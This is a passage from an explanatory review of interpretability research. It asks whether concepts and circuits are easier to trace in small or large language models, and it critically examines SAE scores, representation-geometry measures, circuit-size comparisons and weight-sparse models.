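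The proof establishes only the trade-off and does not show that the scores fail, and the test is stricter than the proof justifies. The theorem is about the least polysemantic SAE possible under given limits. Ordinary training minimises error instead of polysemanticity, so an SAE with looser limits may be more polysemantic, and a score that rates it as more polysemantic would be correct. Still, the explanation scores changed strongly with error and sparsity within one model. If two models' SAEs differ in error or sparsity, a difference in their explanation scores may be unrelated to how polysemantic the models are.

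Measures of overlap between concepts have a similar problem with dictionary size. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found the 80 most active SAE entries for each of four parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B and calculated how much the four groups overlapped. It did the same for the 2,304 coordinates of the model's own activations. The overlap was about 38% for the coordinates, 18% for an SAE with about 16,000 entries, and lower still for one with about 65,000.

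They also scored how distinct a unit's activations are for different concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Parts of speech | Topics of encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B's own coordinates | 0.343 | 0.405 |
| SAE with about 16,000 entries | 0.539 | 0.621 |
| SAE with about 65,000 entries | 0.600 | 0.680 |

All three rows describe the same model. If a researcher used the smaller dictionary for a small model and the larger one for a large model, the large model could look less polysemantic even if the two were equally so. Some of the improvement may also come from how the score is calculated. Any entry that fires on only one of the concepts scores 1, even if it fires just once in the whole dataset, and larger dictionaries tend to have more entries that rarely fire.

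Rare entries can distort explanation scores too, because random test texts seldom activate them. To avoid this, Zhang and Wang gave a language model three texts, with low, medium and high activation for the entry, and asked it to rank them by activation using only the explanation (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026).

They applied this test to more than 600 SAEs, mainly on models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They also sorted the entries by their share of the total activation, since most scores give rarely used entries the same weight as heavily used ones. For the most heavily used quarter, the language model got the full ranking right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The gap is small, but if it varied with model size, the average entry could become cleaner in larger models while the most heavily used ones became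 less clean.

Zhang and Wang also looked for this gap in some larger models:

| Model | SAEs in which the most heavily used quarter did worse |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.0% |

If there were no real difference, we would expect about 50%. The Qwen3 models show no sign of the gap and no steady change with size. Gemma 2 9B seems to show it, but it comes from a different family and has a different type of SAE, so size is not an obvious explanation. Zhang and Wang decline to infer a trend with model size from these results.

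## Whether concepts are better separated in small or large models

Researchers can also compare models by how well their activations separate concepts. If a model represents concepts cleanly, texts about the same concept should produce similar activations even when their spelling or wording differs, and texts about different concepts should produce different activations. Larger models do better in most studies that test this across model sizes. But a few results favour smaller models, and some of the measures change with size for reasons unrelated to concepts.

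### How to measure separation

A common measure of separation is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two activation vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers average it over pairs of texts that share a concept and over pairs that don't. Concepts appear better separated when the gap between the two averages is larger.

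Width alone can change this gap. Random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, as feature directions do. This overlap is about 0.044 at the width of Pythia 70M and 0.016 at the width of Pythia 6.9B. Chance resemblances between unrelated texts could therefore shrink in a wider model even if it had learned nothing more about them.

Real activations are not spread evenly, however, so chance similarity depends on their effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary a lot. If the activations of a model with 4,096 dimensions varied mainly along 50 directions, chance similarities would typically be about 1/√50, or 0.14. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports something similar for a measure that compares the representations of two models. The score that unrelated representations got by chance depended on effective dimension rather than width.

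Activations can also share a large common component. Suppose French texts have activations (10, 1) and German texts (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, even though the second number separates the languages perfectly. If we subtract the average activation, (10, 0), the similarity drops to −1.

A linear probe could still separate the concepts here, because it can ignore the first number. Probe accuracy measures whether concepts can be told apart, however similar the activations look overall. But it also depends on the model's width. With d dimensions, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of up to d + 1 examples. If 2,000 passages were labelled French or German at random, a probe on Pythia 6.9B could fit every label, while one on Pythia 70M almost certainly could not. Comparisons between models therefore need to use accuracy on passages the probe was not trained on.

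Researchers can also find a direction for each concept and measure how much the directions overlap. Wider models have an advantage here too, because the overlap between a fixed set of directions tends to fall as width increases. But overlap doesn't always mean that a model separates concepts poorly. The directions for French and German, for example, might overlap because both languages differ from English.

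### One language in two scripts

People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Switching alphabets changes a sentence's tokens completely but not its meaning, which makes Serbian useful for testing whether surface changes matter. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) used this to compare five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Karne wrote 30 sets of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian scripts. For each sentence, Karne recorded which SAE entries were active at the last token, in three or four layers per model. Karne then compared pairs of sentences using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of entries active in both sentences divided by the number active in at least one. It is 1 if the same entries are active in both sentences and 0 if they share none.

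| Pair of sentences | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence in both scripts | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Original in one script, paraphrase in the other | about 0.48 | about 0.48 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated sentences, one Serbian and one English | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The gap between identical and unrelated Serbian sentences is 0.08 in the smallest model and 0.44 in the largest. If every sentence activated 50 entries, a sentence in the smallest model would share about 33 of them with its copy in the other script and 30 with an unrelated sentence. In the largest model, it would share 39 with its copy and 17 with an unrelated sentence.

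More of the improvement comes from unrelated sentences becoming less similar than from identical ones becoming more similar. Paraphrases in the other script did not become more similar at all. Changing the wording as well as the script lowers the similarity by only about 0.02 in the small model, but by about 0.17 in the large one. The large model is therefore less sensitive to script but more sensitive to wording. Karne suggests that larger models have finer-grained features, which pick up small differences between paraphrases.

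The trend may be partly due to the smallest model knowing little Serbian. If this were the whole explanation, we would expect less improvement in English. But paraphrases and unrelated sentences also became easier to tell apart within a single language and script as models grew, and in the largest model the gap between them was about 0.28 to 0.29 for English and for both forms of Serbian.

The SAEs could also explain part of this result. Karne used dictionaries of 65,536 entries for every model, which is about 100 entries per dimension in the smallest and 12 in the largest, and tested only one setting for how many entries are active. If the small model's SAEs had more entries that are active on almost any text, unrelated sentences would look more alike in that model. Using the last token may have a similar effect. In most written sentences this token is a full stop, and a small model might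 represent the full stop there but little of the sentence before it. Comparing the raw activations, averaged over all the tokens of a sentence, would help rule out both explanations.

### Activations that point the same way

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, measured cosine similarities without an SAE. They gave models 100 Wikipedia passages and, at every layer, compared each token's activations with those of every other token in the same passage. In GPT-2 small, the similarities rose from layer to layer until nearly all were close to 1, so the activations lay within a narrow cone, an effect they call embedding condensation. Qwen3-0.6B showed a milder form of it. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, the similarities stayed moderate or fell again after an initial rise.

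The researchers found less condensation in larger models in all five families they tested (GPT-2, Bloom and three generations of Qwen). The pattern also held for medical questions and film reviews.

To compare models, they ranked each model's layers by average similarity and correlated this ranking with depth. This correlation measures how consistently similarity rises through the layers, but not how high it gets. A model whose average rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.12 scores 1, and one whose average falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.80 scores −1, although the activations in the second model are far more alike. The average similarity in the last few layers, which doesn't have this problem, showed the same trend but less clearly.

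Liu, Sun and colleagues also trained four models like GPT-2 that differed only in the number of neurons per layer, and those with more neurons had less condensation. Since all four had the same width and depth, this result can't be due to random vectors being closer to right angles in wider models. This is the paper's best evidence that size itself makes a difference.

However, the four models were trained on only a billion tokens of text, compared with 300 billion for the Pythia models. In a separate test on OLMo 3 7B, condensation was strongest before training began and decreased during training. The models with more neurons might therefore just have moved away from their starting point faster, in which case longer training could narrow the difference.

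Small Qwen2.5 models trained to reproduce the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, were about as condensed as those without this training. Penalising condensation directly did spread the activations out. Training Qwen3-0.6B from scratch with such a penalty raised its average score on ten benchmarks from 34.8 to 36.0. Condensation may therefore do some harm, but the benchmarks don't test whether concepts became easier to read.

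The whole study has the same limitation, because it compares the tokens of a passage without labelling any concepts. Some similarity is desirable, since tokens from one passage often share a topic and a language. The researchers also did not subtract the average activation first, so the similarities could be high because of a large common component, as in the example of French and German. In that case, a probe could still separate the concepts perfectly in a severely condensed small model. Repeating the measurements after subtracting the average, and training probes on the same layers, would show whether the cone makes concepts harder to read.

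### Narrow models and their last layers

A common component of this kind may be part of what Xu (2026) found in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*. Xu asked whether distances between activations reflect what matters for predicting the next token. The unembedding, the final matrix that scores possible next tokens, responds more strongly to some directions than to others. Xu tested whether distances between a layer's activations matched distances along those directions better than distances along random ones.

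In the middle layers of seven Pythia models and three others, they did, by a wide margin (9 to 24 standard deviations at the peak). In the late layers, the result depended on width. Models with a width of 1,024 or less gradually lost this organisation during training, even as their predictions kept improving, while models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. Among the Pythia models, the change comes between 410M and 1B. Depth is unlikely to be the reason, because Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B both have 24 layers, but only the larger model kept the organisation.

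The small models still had the underlying structure. A few dominant directions had moved away from the directions the unembedding uses, and removing those dominant directions restored the match. Distances measured in the late layers of Pythia 410M would therefore show less structure than is there, while a probe could learn to ignore the dominant directions.

Xu's claim about size needs confirmation. In November 2026, Xu replaced the preprint with *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, which addresses a different question and doesn't repeat the claim in its main text. The newer paper gives another reason to be careful with distances. Xu changed the final activations of ten models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the scores of all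 tokens less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the predictions several times as much.

The reason is that these directions help to decide between the few most likely tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, a tiny change can switch a model's prediction from "cup" to "glass" while barely changing the scores of thousands of implausible tokens. Two activations can therefore have a cosine similarity close to 1 and still lead to different predictions. The effect appeared in every model, so it affects measurements on both small and large models.

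### Where narrower models keep more meaning

*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports a result that favours narrower models. When a network starts learning to predict the next token, its representations are arranged by meaning, so "cat" might be close to "dog" and far from "car". Later in training, they move towards an arrangement that depends only on which token comes next, with all the possible next tokens equally far apart.

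The paper tracks this change by comparing the similarities between representations with two patterns, one expected from meaning and one in which all answers are equally far apart. In an experiment that varied width and depth, narrower models stayed closer to the meaning pattern until late in training, while wider ones moved further towards equal spacing. Depth had a smaller effect.

Which model is cleaner depends on what one wants from it. The equal spacing in wider models keeps different answers far apart, but it also removes information about which concepts are related. A researcher looking for a direction that all animals share would do better if "cat" and "dog" were close together.

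This may also fit Xu's result that the late layers of wide models were better organised for prediction. Narrow models could keep more of an arrangement by meaning because they never arrange their late layers around the next token as fully as wide models do. The main measurements in *Structure Before Collapse* come from the final layer, where the shift towards equal spacing is strongest. Intermediate layers can keep more of both arrangements, so a concept that is hard to find in the last layer of a wide model may be easier to find in an earlier one.

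### Is it really size?

Other measurements of geometry depend only weakly on parameter count. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) tested how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances on a tree, as they might if a model arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Size made little difference on average across all prompts, but the resemblance increased with size on some kinds of text and decreased on others. Among the Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics, the 7B model was less tree-like than its smaller counterpart on every kind of text, with the largest difference on programming problems. Most of the differences between sizes appeared in the first few layers and at the very end, so measuring only the last layer could give a misleading picture of the whole model.

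*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined 108 models and found that batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates, affected how many directions the unembedding uses. Developers often choose different batch sizes for small and large models, so an effect of batch size could be mistaken for an effect of model size.

A model's ability may predict how it represents concepts better than its size does. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* measured how a change of context moves the activations of about 1,000 words, and compared the pattern of these movements in other models with the pattern in Qwen2.5-32B. By one measure, similarity to Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but at only 0.31 with model size, which was not statistically significant. By another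 measure, the correlations were 0.81 with MMLU scores and 0.67 with size.

A smaller model from one family often matches or outperforms a larger model from another. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 47.5% on MMLU, slightly more than Llama 2 7B at 45.3%. If concept separation also increases with ability, comparing these two models would make small models look better than a comparison within a single family would. The study doesn't test this, because a model can resemble Qwen2.5-32B without separating concepts well.

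The LessWrong post *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* measures separation, but it compares only GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B. These models differ in developer, design, training data and SAEs as well as in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Its numbers are more useful as an example of how different measures can give conflicting results.

The author took 241 sets of texts, each of which expressed one idea in two or three forms, such as Python code and pseudocode. The similarities are between the SAE activations of the texts:

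| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, same topic | 0.503 | 0.825 |
| Cosine similarity, different topics | 0.137 | 0.695 |
| Gap | 0.366 | 0.130 |

By this measure, the small model separates topics almost three times as well. But by silhouette score, which takes into account how far apart all the texts are, the difference between clustering by topic and clustering by form was larger in Gemma (0.080 in favor of topic) than in GPT-2 (0.042).

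Gemma's similarities are high partly because each text activated 7–38% of its SAE entries, compared with about 1% for GPT-2. If we treat 1 minus the cosine similarity as a distance, the two models are nearly the same, with texts on the same topic 42% closer together than texts on different topics in GPT-2 and 43% closer in Gemma. But the post also gives another set of cosine similarities for the same comparison, which yields 45% for GPT-2 and 65% for Gemma.

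One result favours the small model more clearly. Clustering by topic appeared in every layer of GPT-2 that the author examined, but only in the last layer of Gemma. However, the author examined only four layers of each model, and all four of Gemma's were more than halfway through the network.

### Models trained to keep concepts apart

The most detailed results on size come from models designed to be interpretable. Guide Labs, a company that builds such models, reports in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) that its models separate concepts more cleanly as they get larger. During training, these models learn to recognise a fixed list of more than 33,000 concepts, which the company has labelled in the training text.

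A concept module sits between the last layer and the unembedding. It rewrites the activation as

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

where k̂ is the part made up of labelled concepts, û the part made up of other concepts that the model discovers during training, and ε whatever is left over. The unembedding is linear, so the score of every possible next token is also a sum of these parts. Someone can therefore work out exactly how much a given concept contributed to a prediction.

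Guide Labs trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text and tracked four properties:

- how accurately the module detects the labelled concepts in new text
- how well it keeps the labelled part and the discovered part from carrying the same information
- how much of each prediction comes from concepts rather than from the leftover part
- how well the words that a concept makes more likely match its label, as rated by another language model.

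All four improved with the total amount of computation used in training. To separate the effect of model size from that of training data, the company fitted each property m with the formula

m(P, D) = e ± (A_P P^−α + A_D D^−β)

where P is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and e the value that the property approaches as both grow. The sign is positive for errors, which fall towards e, and negative for scores, which rise towards it. The numbers A_P and α describe the effect of parameters, and A_D and β the effect of data.

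More parameters mainly improved the detection of concepts and the separation between the labelled and discovered parts, while more training text mainly improved the match between concepts and their labels. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of computation, a developer can increase one only by reducing the other. A model with 1.2 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes about as much computation to train as one with 2.4 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens. According to the fitted trends, the larger model would separate the labelled and discovered parts better, but its concepts would match their labels less well.

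Computation alone explained 49–75% of the variation between models (measured by R²), and the formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens explained 62–94%. Some of that gain is expected because the second formula has five adjustable numbers instead of three. The trends also predicted the results for Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model fairly well. According to the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the model's concepts scored 3.77 out of 5 for how well they matched their labels, against a predicted 3.87. The separation between the labelled and discovered parts was better than predicted.

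"Separation" has an unusual meaning here. It compares the labelled concepts as a group with the discovered concepts as a group, and doesn't measure whether one labelled concept is distinct from another. A module that constantly confused French with German could still score well on separation, as long as the discovered part carried no information about either language. Detection accuracy is closer to the usual meaning, because confusing French with German would lower it.

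The smallest models are also at a disadvantage because the list of concepts is the same at every size. The concept module takes up about 89% of the parameters in the 10-million-parameter model, but only 4% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models therefore have more room for the same labelled concepts. This resembles the toy networks in which adding neurons for a fixed set of features made more of the neurons monosemantic. An ordinary language model has no fixed list of concepts and may use the extra room for new features.

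Guide Labs attributes the trend to its training method and accepts that superposition could well get worse with size in models trained the usual way. Its results show that a developer can make certain kinds of separation improve with size by training for them, but they don't show that concepts are better separated in larger Pythia or Qwen2.5 models.

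## Whether behaviours are easier to trace in small models

Researchers trace the circuit behind a behaviour to learn how a model uses a concept, which finding the concept in the model's activations doesn't show. If small models are easier to interpret in this sense, their circuits should have fewer components or take less work to understand. Within one model family, circuits tend to have more components in larger models, but the trend is uneven. The biggest reported differences are between model families and between training methods.

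### Finding a circuit by removing parts

A common test case is the Mary and John task, for example with the sentence "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to". The model's scores for possible next tokens are called logits, and researchers measure performance by

logit(Mary) − logit(John)

Researchers then ablate (remove) one attention head at a time by replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on a sentence where the right answer is John. Suppose the difference is 2.0 for the intact model, 0.5 without head A and 1.9 without head B. In that case, head A matters a lot for this task and head B hardly at all.

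Researchers can measure a circuit's size by counting how many heads they must remove before the behaviour breaks, or by finding the smallest set of components that still does the task when everything else is replaced. The two counts can differ. If three heads can each do the task alone, researchers must remove all three to break the behaviour but need to keep only one to preserve it. If the three heads form a chain, removing any one breaks the behaviour, but all three are needed to preserve it.

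Neither count measures polysemanticity. One model might have a single head that matters for the Mary and John task, and that head might also copy dates and file names. Another model might spread the task over 50 heads that do nothing else. The first model has a smaller circuit, but the head in it is more polysemantic.

### From GPT-2 to Chinchilla

Researchers first worked out the Mary and John circuit in the smallest GPT-2 model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried similar methods on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, to study how it picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

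Apart from a rescaling step, a model's logits are the sum of its components' contributions, so the researchers could calculate each component's direct effect on the correct letter's logit. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects. When the researchers replaced these 45 components' activations with those from another question, the model mostly switched to that question's answer.

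Finding these components was feasible even in a very large model, but understanding them was harder. Some heads attended to the letter of the correct answer, apparently based on something like its position in the list, such as second. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, this explanation accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The 45 components are also mainly the last steps of the circuit, and many of the earlier steps remained unexplored.

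The smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task, so nobody could check whether the behaviour would have been easier to trace in them. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 68% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Comparisons across sizes are limited to behaviours that small models have, and these tend to be simple.

### The same steps with more components

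In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks that small models can learn: naming the recipient, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

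Pythia 70M never learned to name the recipient, but the models with 160 million parameters or more did, all in much the same way. One group of heads detects that "John" has already appeared, a second group uses this to steer attention away from "John", and a third copies the remaining name. Other heads help by lowering the score of the repeated name. There were small differences between models; Pythia 160M, for example, lacked one of the types of head that detect repetition in the larger models. Someone who had worked out the steps in Pythia 160M would still have known what to look for in Pythia 2.8B.

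The number of components in the circuit rose with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for the later-year task, 0.72 for both naming the recipient and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. This is the most direct evidence that behaviours are easier to trace in small models, but it is weak. With only six Pythia models in this range, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation for the later-year task does. A correlation also doesn't show how steep the rise is, so circuits may have grown much more slowly than the models and taken up a smaller share of the larger ones.

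The small models were harder to study in one respect, because the heads in their circuits changed more during training than those in the larger models. In Pythia 160M, a head that copied names stopped doing so after about 30 billion tokens, and other heads took over while the circuit's overall steps stayed the same.

Fine-tuning can also shift a circuit. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the attention parts of circuits shifted strongly, even for a task the model already did well, while the MLP parts shifted less. Comparing circuits across model sizes therefore also requires models with similar fine-tuning.

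### The work involved in a large model

A list of heads is a coarse description, because each head can do many things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a finer method. They train a replacement for the model's MLP layers that uses many sparsely active features, much like the features of an SAE. For a given prompt, they then graph how the active features affect each other and the output. Even after they discard about nine-tenths of the nodes, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

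Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for one prompt, even one with only tens of words.

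Some of the difficulty is unrelated to model size. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it took its answer from the letter next to the correct year, but not how it identified that year. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the method would explain just as little about a two-layer model that completes "Aunt" with "Sally" because "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier.

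The tools take more compute to train for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training the replacement layers would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, which is 18 times as long for a model 4.5 times as large. Part of the increase comes from the choice to use 2.5 times as many features and three times as much training text in the larger run.

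A larger model could also need fewer separate explanations. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did, so a circuit traced in English is more likely to apply in French too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made circuit tracing available for open models, and researchers could now use it to compare models of several sizes from one family.

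### Pythia against Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of a model's attention matters more than its size. It compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, which use a different kind of attention.

An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each earlier one. What it then averages are the tokens' values. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. The output of head i in group g is

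softmax(Q_i K_gᵀ / √d) V_g

where Q_i holds the head's queries, K_g and V_g the group's keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Sharing saves memory when the model generates text. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 14 query heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. In the 1.5B model six heads share a set, and in the 7B model seven do.

Venkatesh tested three behaviours. The first was naming the recipient. The second was induction, in which a model sees a random sequence containing A followed by B, then A again, and should predict B. The third was recalling facts, such as the capital of France, from a set of 493. For each behaviour, Venkatesh removed heads one after another and counted how many removals caused 80% damage:

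| Model | Recipient | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 models need fewer removals in every column, but the effect of size within each family is inconsistent. Induction takes somewhat more removals in the larger models. Naming the recipient takes fewer in the two larger Pythia models than in the smallest. For factual recall in Pythia, the number of removals falls steeply with size on the facts each model knows, but falls and then rises on the shared facts.

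Pythia 160M did worse than random guessing on induction, so there was no working behaviour to break, and removing 20 heads made no difference. Its entry for induction is therefore not a circuit size. The 135 heads removed for facts are also hard to call a circuit, because the model has only 144.

### What one removal removes

The counts for the two families use different units. Each removal disables one head in Pythia, but in Qwen2.5 it takes out a shared set of keys and values, which disables all six or seven heads that use it. Venkatesh mentions this in an appendix and considers it part of the reason the damage is so concentrated.

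The results suggest that this happened on the recipient task. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five highest-scoring heads all belong to one group, as we would expect if each test had removed the same shared keys and values. If the induction experiment worked the same way, the 2, 6 and 6 removals in Qwen2.5 disabled up to 14, 36 and 42 heads. Pythia's 22 and 28 removals would then no longer look large by comparison.

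Even with matching units, the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the attention design. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the families also differ in training data, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and training recipe, and separating these would require models that differ only in whether they use grouped-query attention. The prompts that tested factual knowledge also differed, with sentences to complete for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen2.5.

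Venkatesh also reports that Qwen2.5's circuits are more stable than Pythia's, since the same heads matter for the facts each Qwen2.5 model knows and for the shared facts, while the heads that matter in Pythia change. But the shared facts make up 70–86% of the facts each Qwen2.5 model knows, compared with 24% for Pythia 6.9B and 32% for Pythia 1.4B. This greater overlap could by itself explain why the heads change less in Qwen2.5.

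### Layer 0 and general damage

Venkatesh found that removing all the heads in the first attention layer, layer 0, reduced accuracy on facts by 36.4% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition in which factual recall comes to depend on a single bottleneck at some size between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Studying the 0.5B model alone would not have revealed this dependence.

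However, every later layer builds on the output of layer 0, so removing that layer's attention may damage the model's use of language in general. Later layers might store and retrieve the facts but no longer get usable input. In both larger Qwen2.5 models, the same group of layer 0 heads mattered most for recalling facts and for naming the recipient. These tasks are very different, so the group looks more like something the whole model relies on than a circuit for either task.

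As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle layers and found no damage on the recipient task. For facts, removing heads in other layers of the 1.5B model even improved accuracy. These results show that the model can work without some heads, but not that it can still process ordinary text without layer 0. Measuring the model's loss on unrelated text after the same removal would test that directly.

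One result suggests that the damage is not completely general. Removing the 1.5B model's most important head lowered its logit difference on the recipient task from 1.37 to −1.03, so it came to prefer the wrong name. If the model had lost all information about the names, we would expect a difference near zero. But a damaged model might favour "John" simply because that name appears twice.

Layer 0 also plays a different role in the two families. Pythia's first MLP receives only the current token, so removing the first layer's attention doesn't affect that MLP. In Qwen2.5, the first MLP receives the attention's output, so removing the attention affects both parts of the layer.

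### The smallest Qwen2.5 model

The objection about general damage applies less to Qwen2.5-0.5B, because its two tasks depended on different layers. The most important head for naming the recipient was in layer 23, the last layer. Removing it lowered the logit difference by 137.5%, from 0.389 to −0.146. The most important head for facts was in layer 4.

It is unclear how many removals it takes to break factual recall in this model. Venkatesh's table and one passage of the text give one, but another passage gives eight, which fits other numbers in the paper better. The intact model recalled 267 of the 493 facts (54%). Removing layers 0 and 4 together reduced accuracy to 12.7%, a relative drop of about 77%, and it is hard to see how removing one head from layer 4 could have done more damage.

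The nature of the supposed phase transition depends on how many removals the 0.5B model requires. If one removal is enough at every size, the circuit changes location between 0.5B and 1.5B but doesn't become more concentrated. If the 0.5B model requires eight, the circuit is more concentrated in the larger models, which is the opposite of what people usually expect. Either way, three sizes are too few to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

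The paper has a similar inconsistency about layer 0. The text attributes the drops of 36.4%, 97.2% and 92.8% to removing one shared set of keys and values, while the table attributes them to removing every head in the layer.

### Training a model to have small circuits

In all these studies, researchers search for circuits in models that were not trained to have simple ones. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

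The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that reached a given level of performance with all other parts frozen at their average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting its connections (nonzero weights). The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

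In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second neuron's output to copy its type to the end.

In another task, the model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may work in a similar way.

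With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider improved this trade-off, so a larger model could have smaller circuits at the same level of performance. When the model grew but the number of nonzero weights stayed fixed, predictions improved and circuits shrank. This doesn't show that an ordinary model becomes easier to trace as it grows, because its number of nonzero weights grows too.

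Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to be nearly as efficient. Some parts of the circuits remained polysemantic, especially in more complex tasks. Understanding a circuit took a researcher about a day, even though the team chose three that looked simple. Anthropic reports a few hours for a prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the explanations of the sparse circuits are much more complete.

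A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. The models it studies are all small: OpenAI's sparse coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia 70M as a further dense comparison. OpenAI's team had proposed building sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and training sparse models to mirror existing dense ones. Their early tests of the second idea used a four-layer dense model. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with the other kind of mark.

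## What a study of one 0.5-billion-parameter model can show

Many interpretability researchers study a single small model because it needs little memory and compute. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B take up about 1 gigabyte, compared with 15 for the 7B model and 145 for the 72B one. Anyone can download the small model and run it on a consumer graphics card. Training interpretability tools for a model of about this size also takes little compute. The SAEs for Qwen3-0.6B in *qwen3 0.6b SAE* took about three hours to train on one rented GPU.

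Studying several models takes much more work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, but it examines SAE features only in Gemma 2 2B, which already had public SAEs. The other four models would have needed 108 new SAEs, one for each layer.

### What one model can establish

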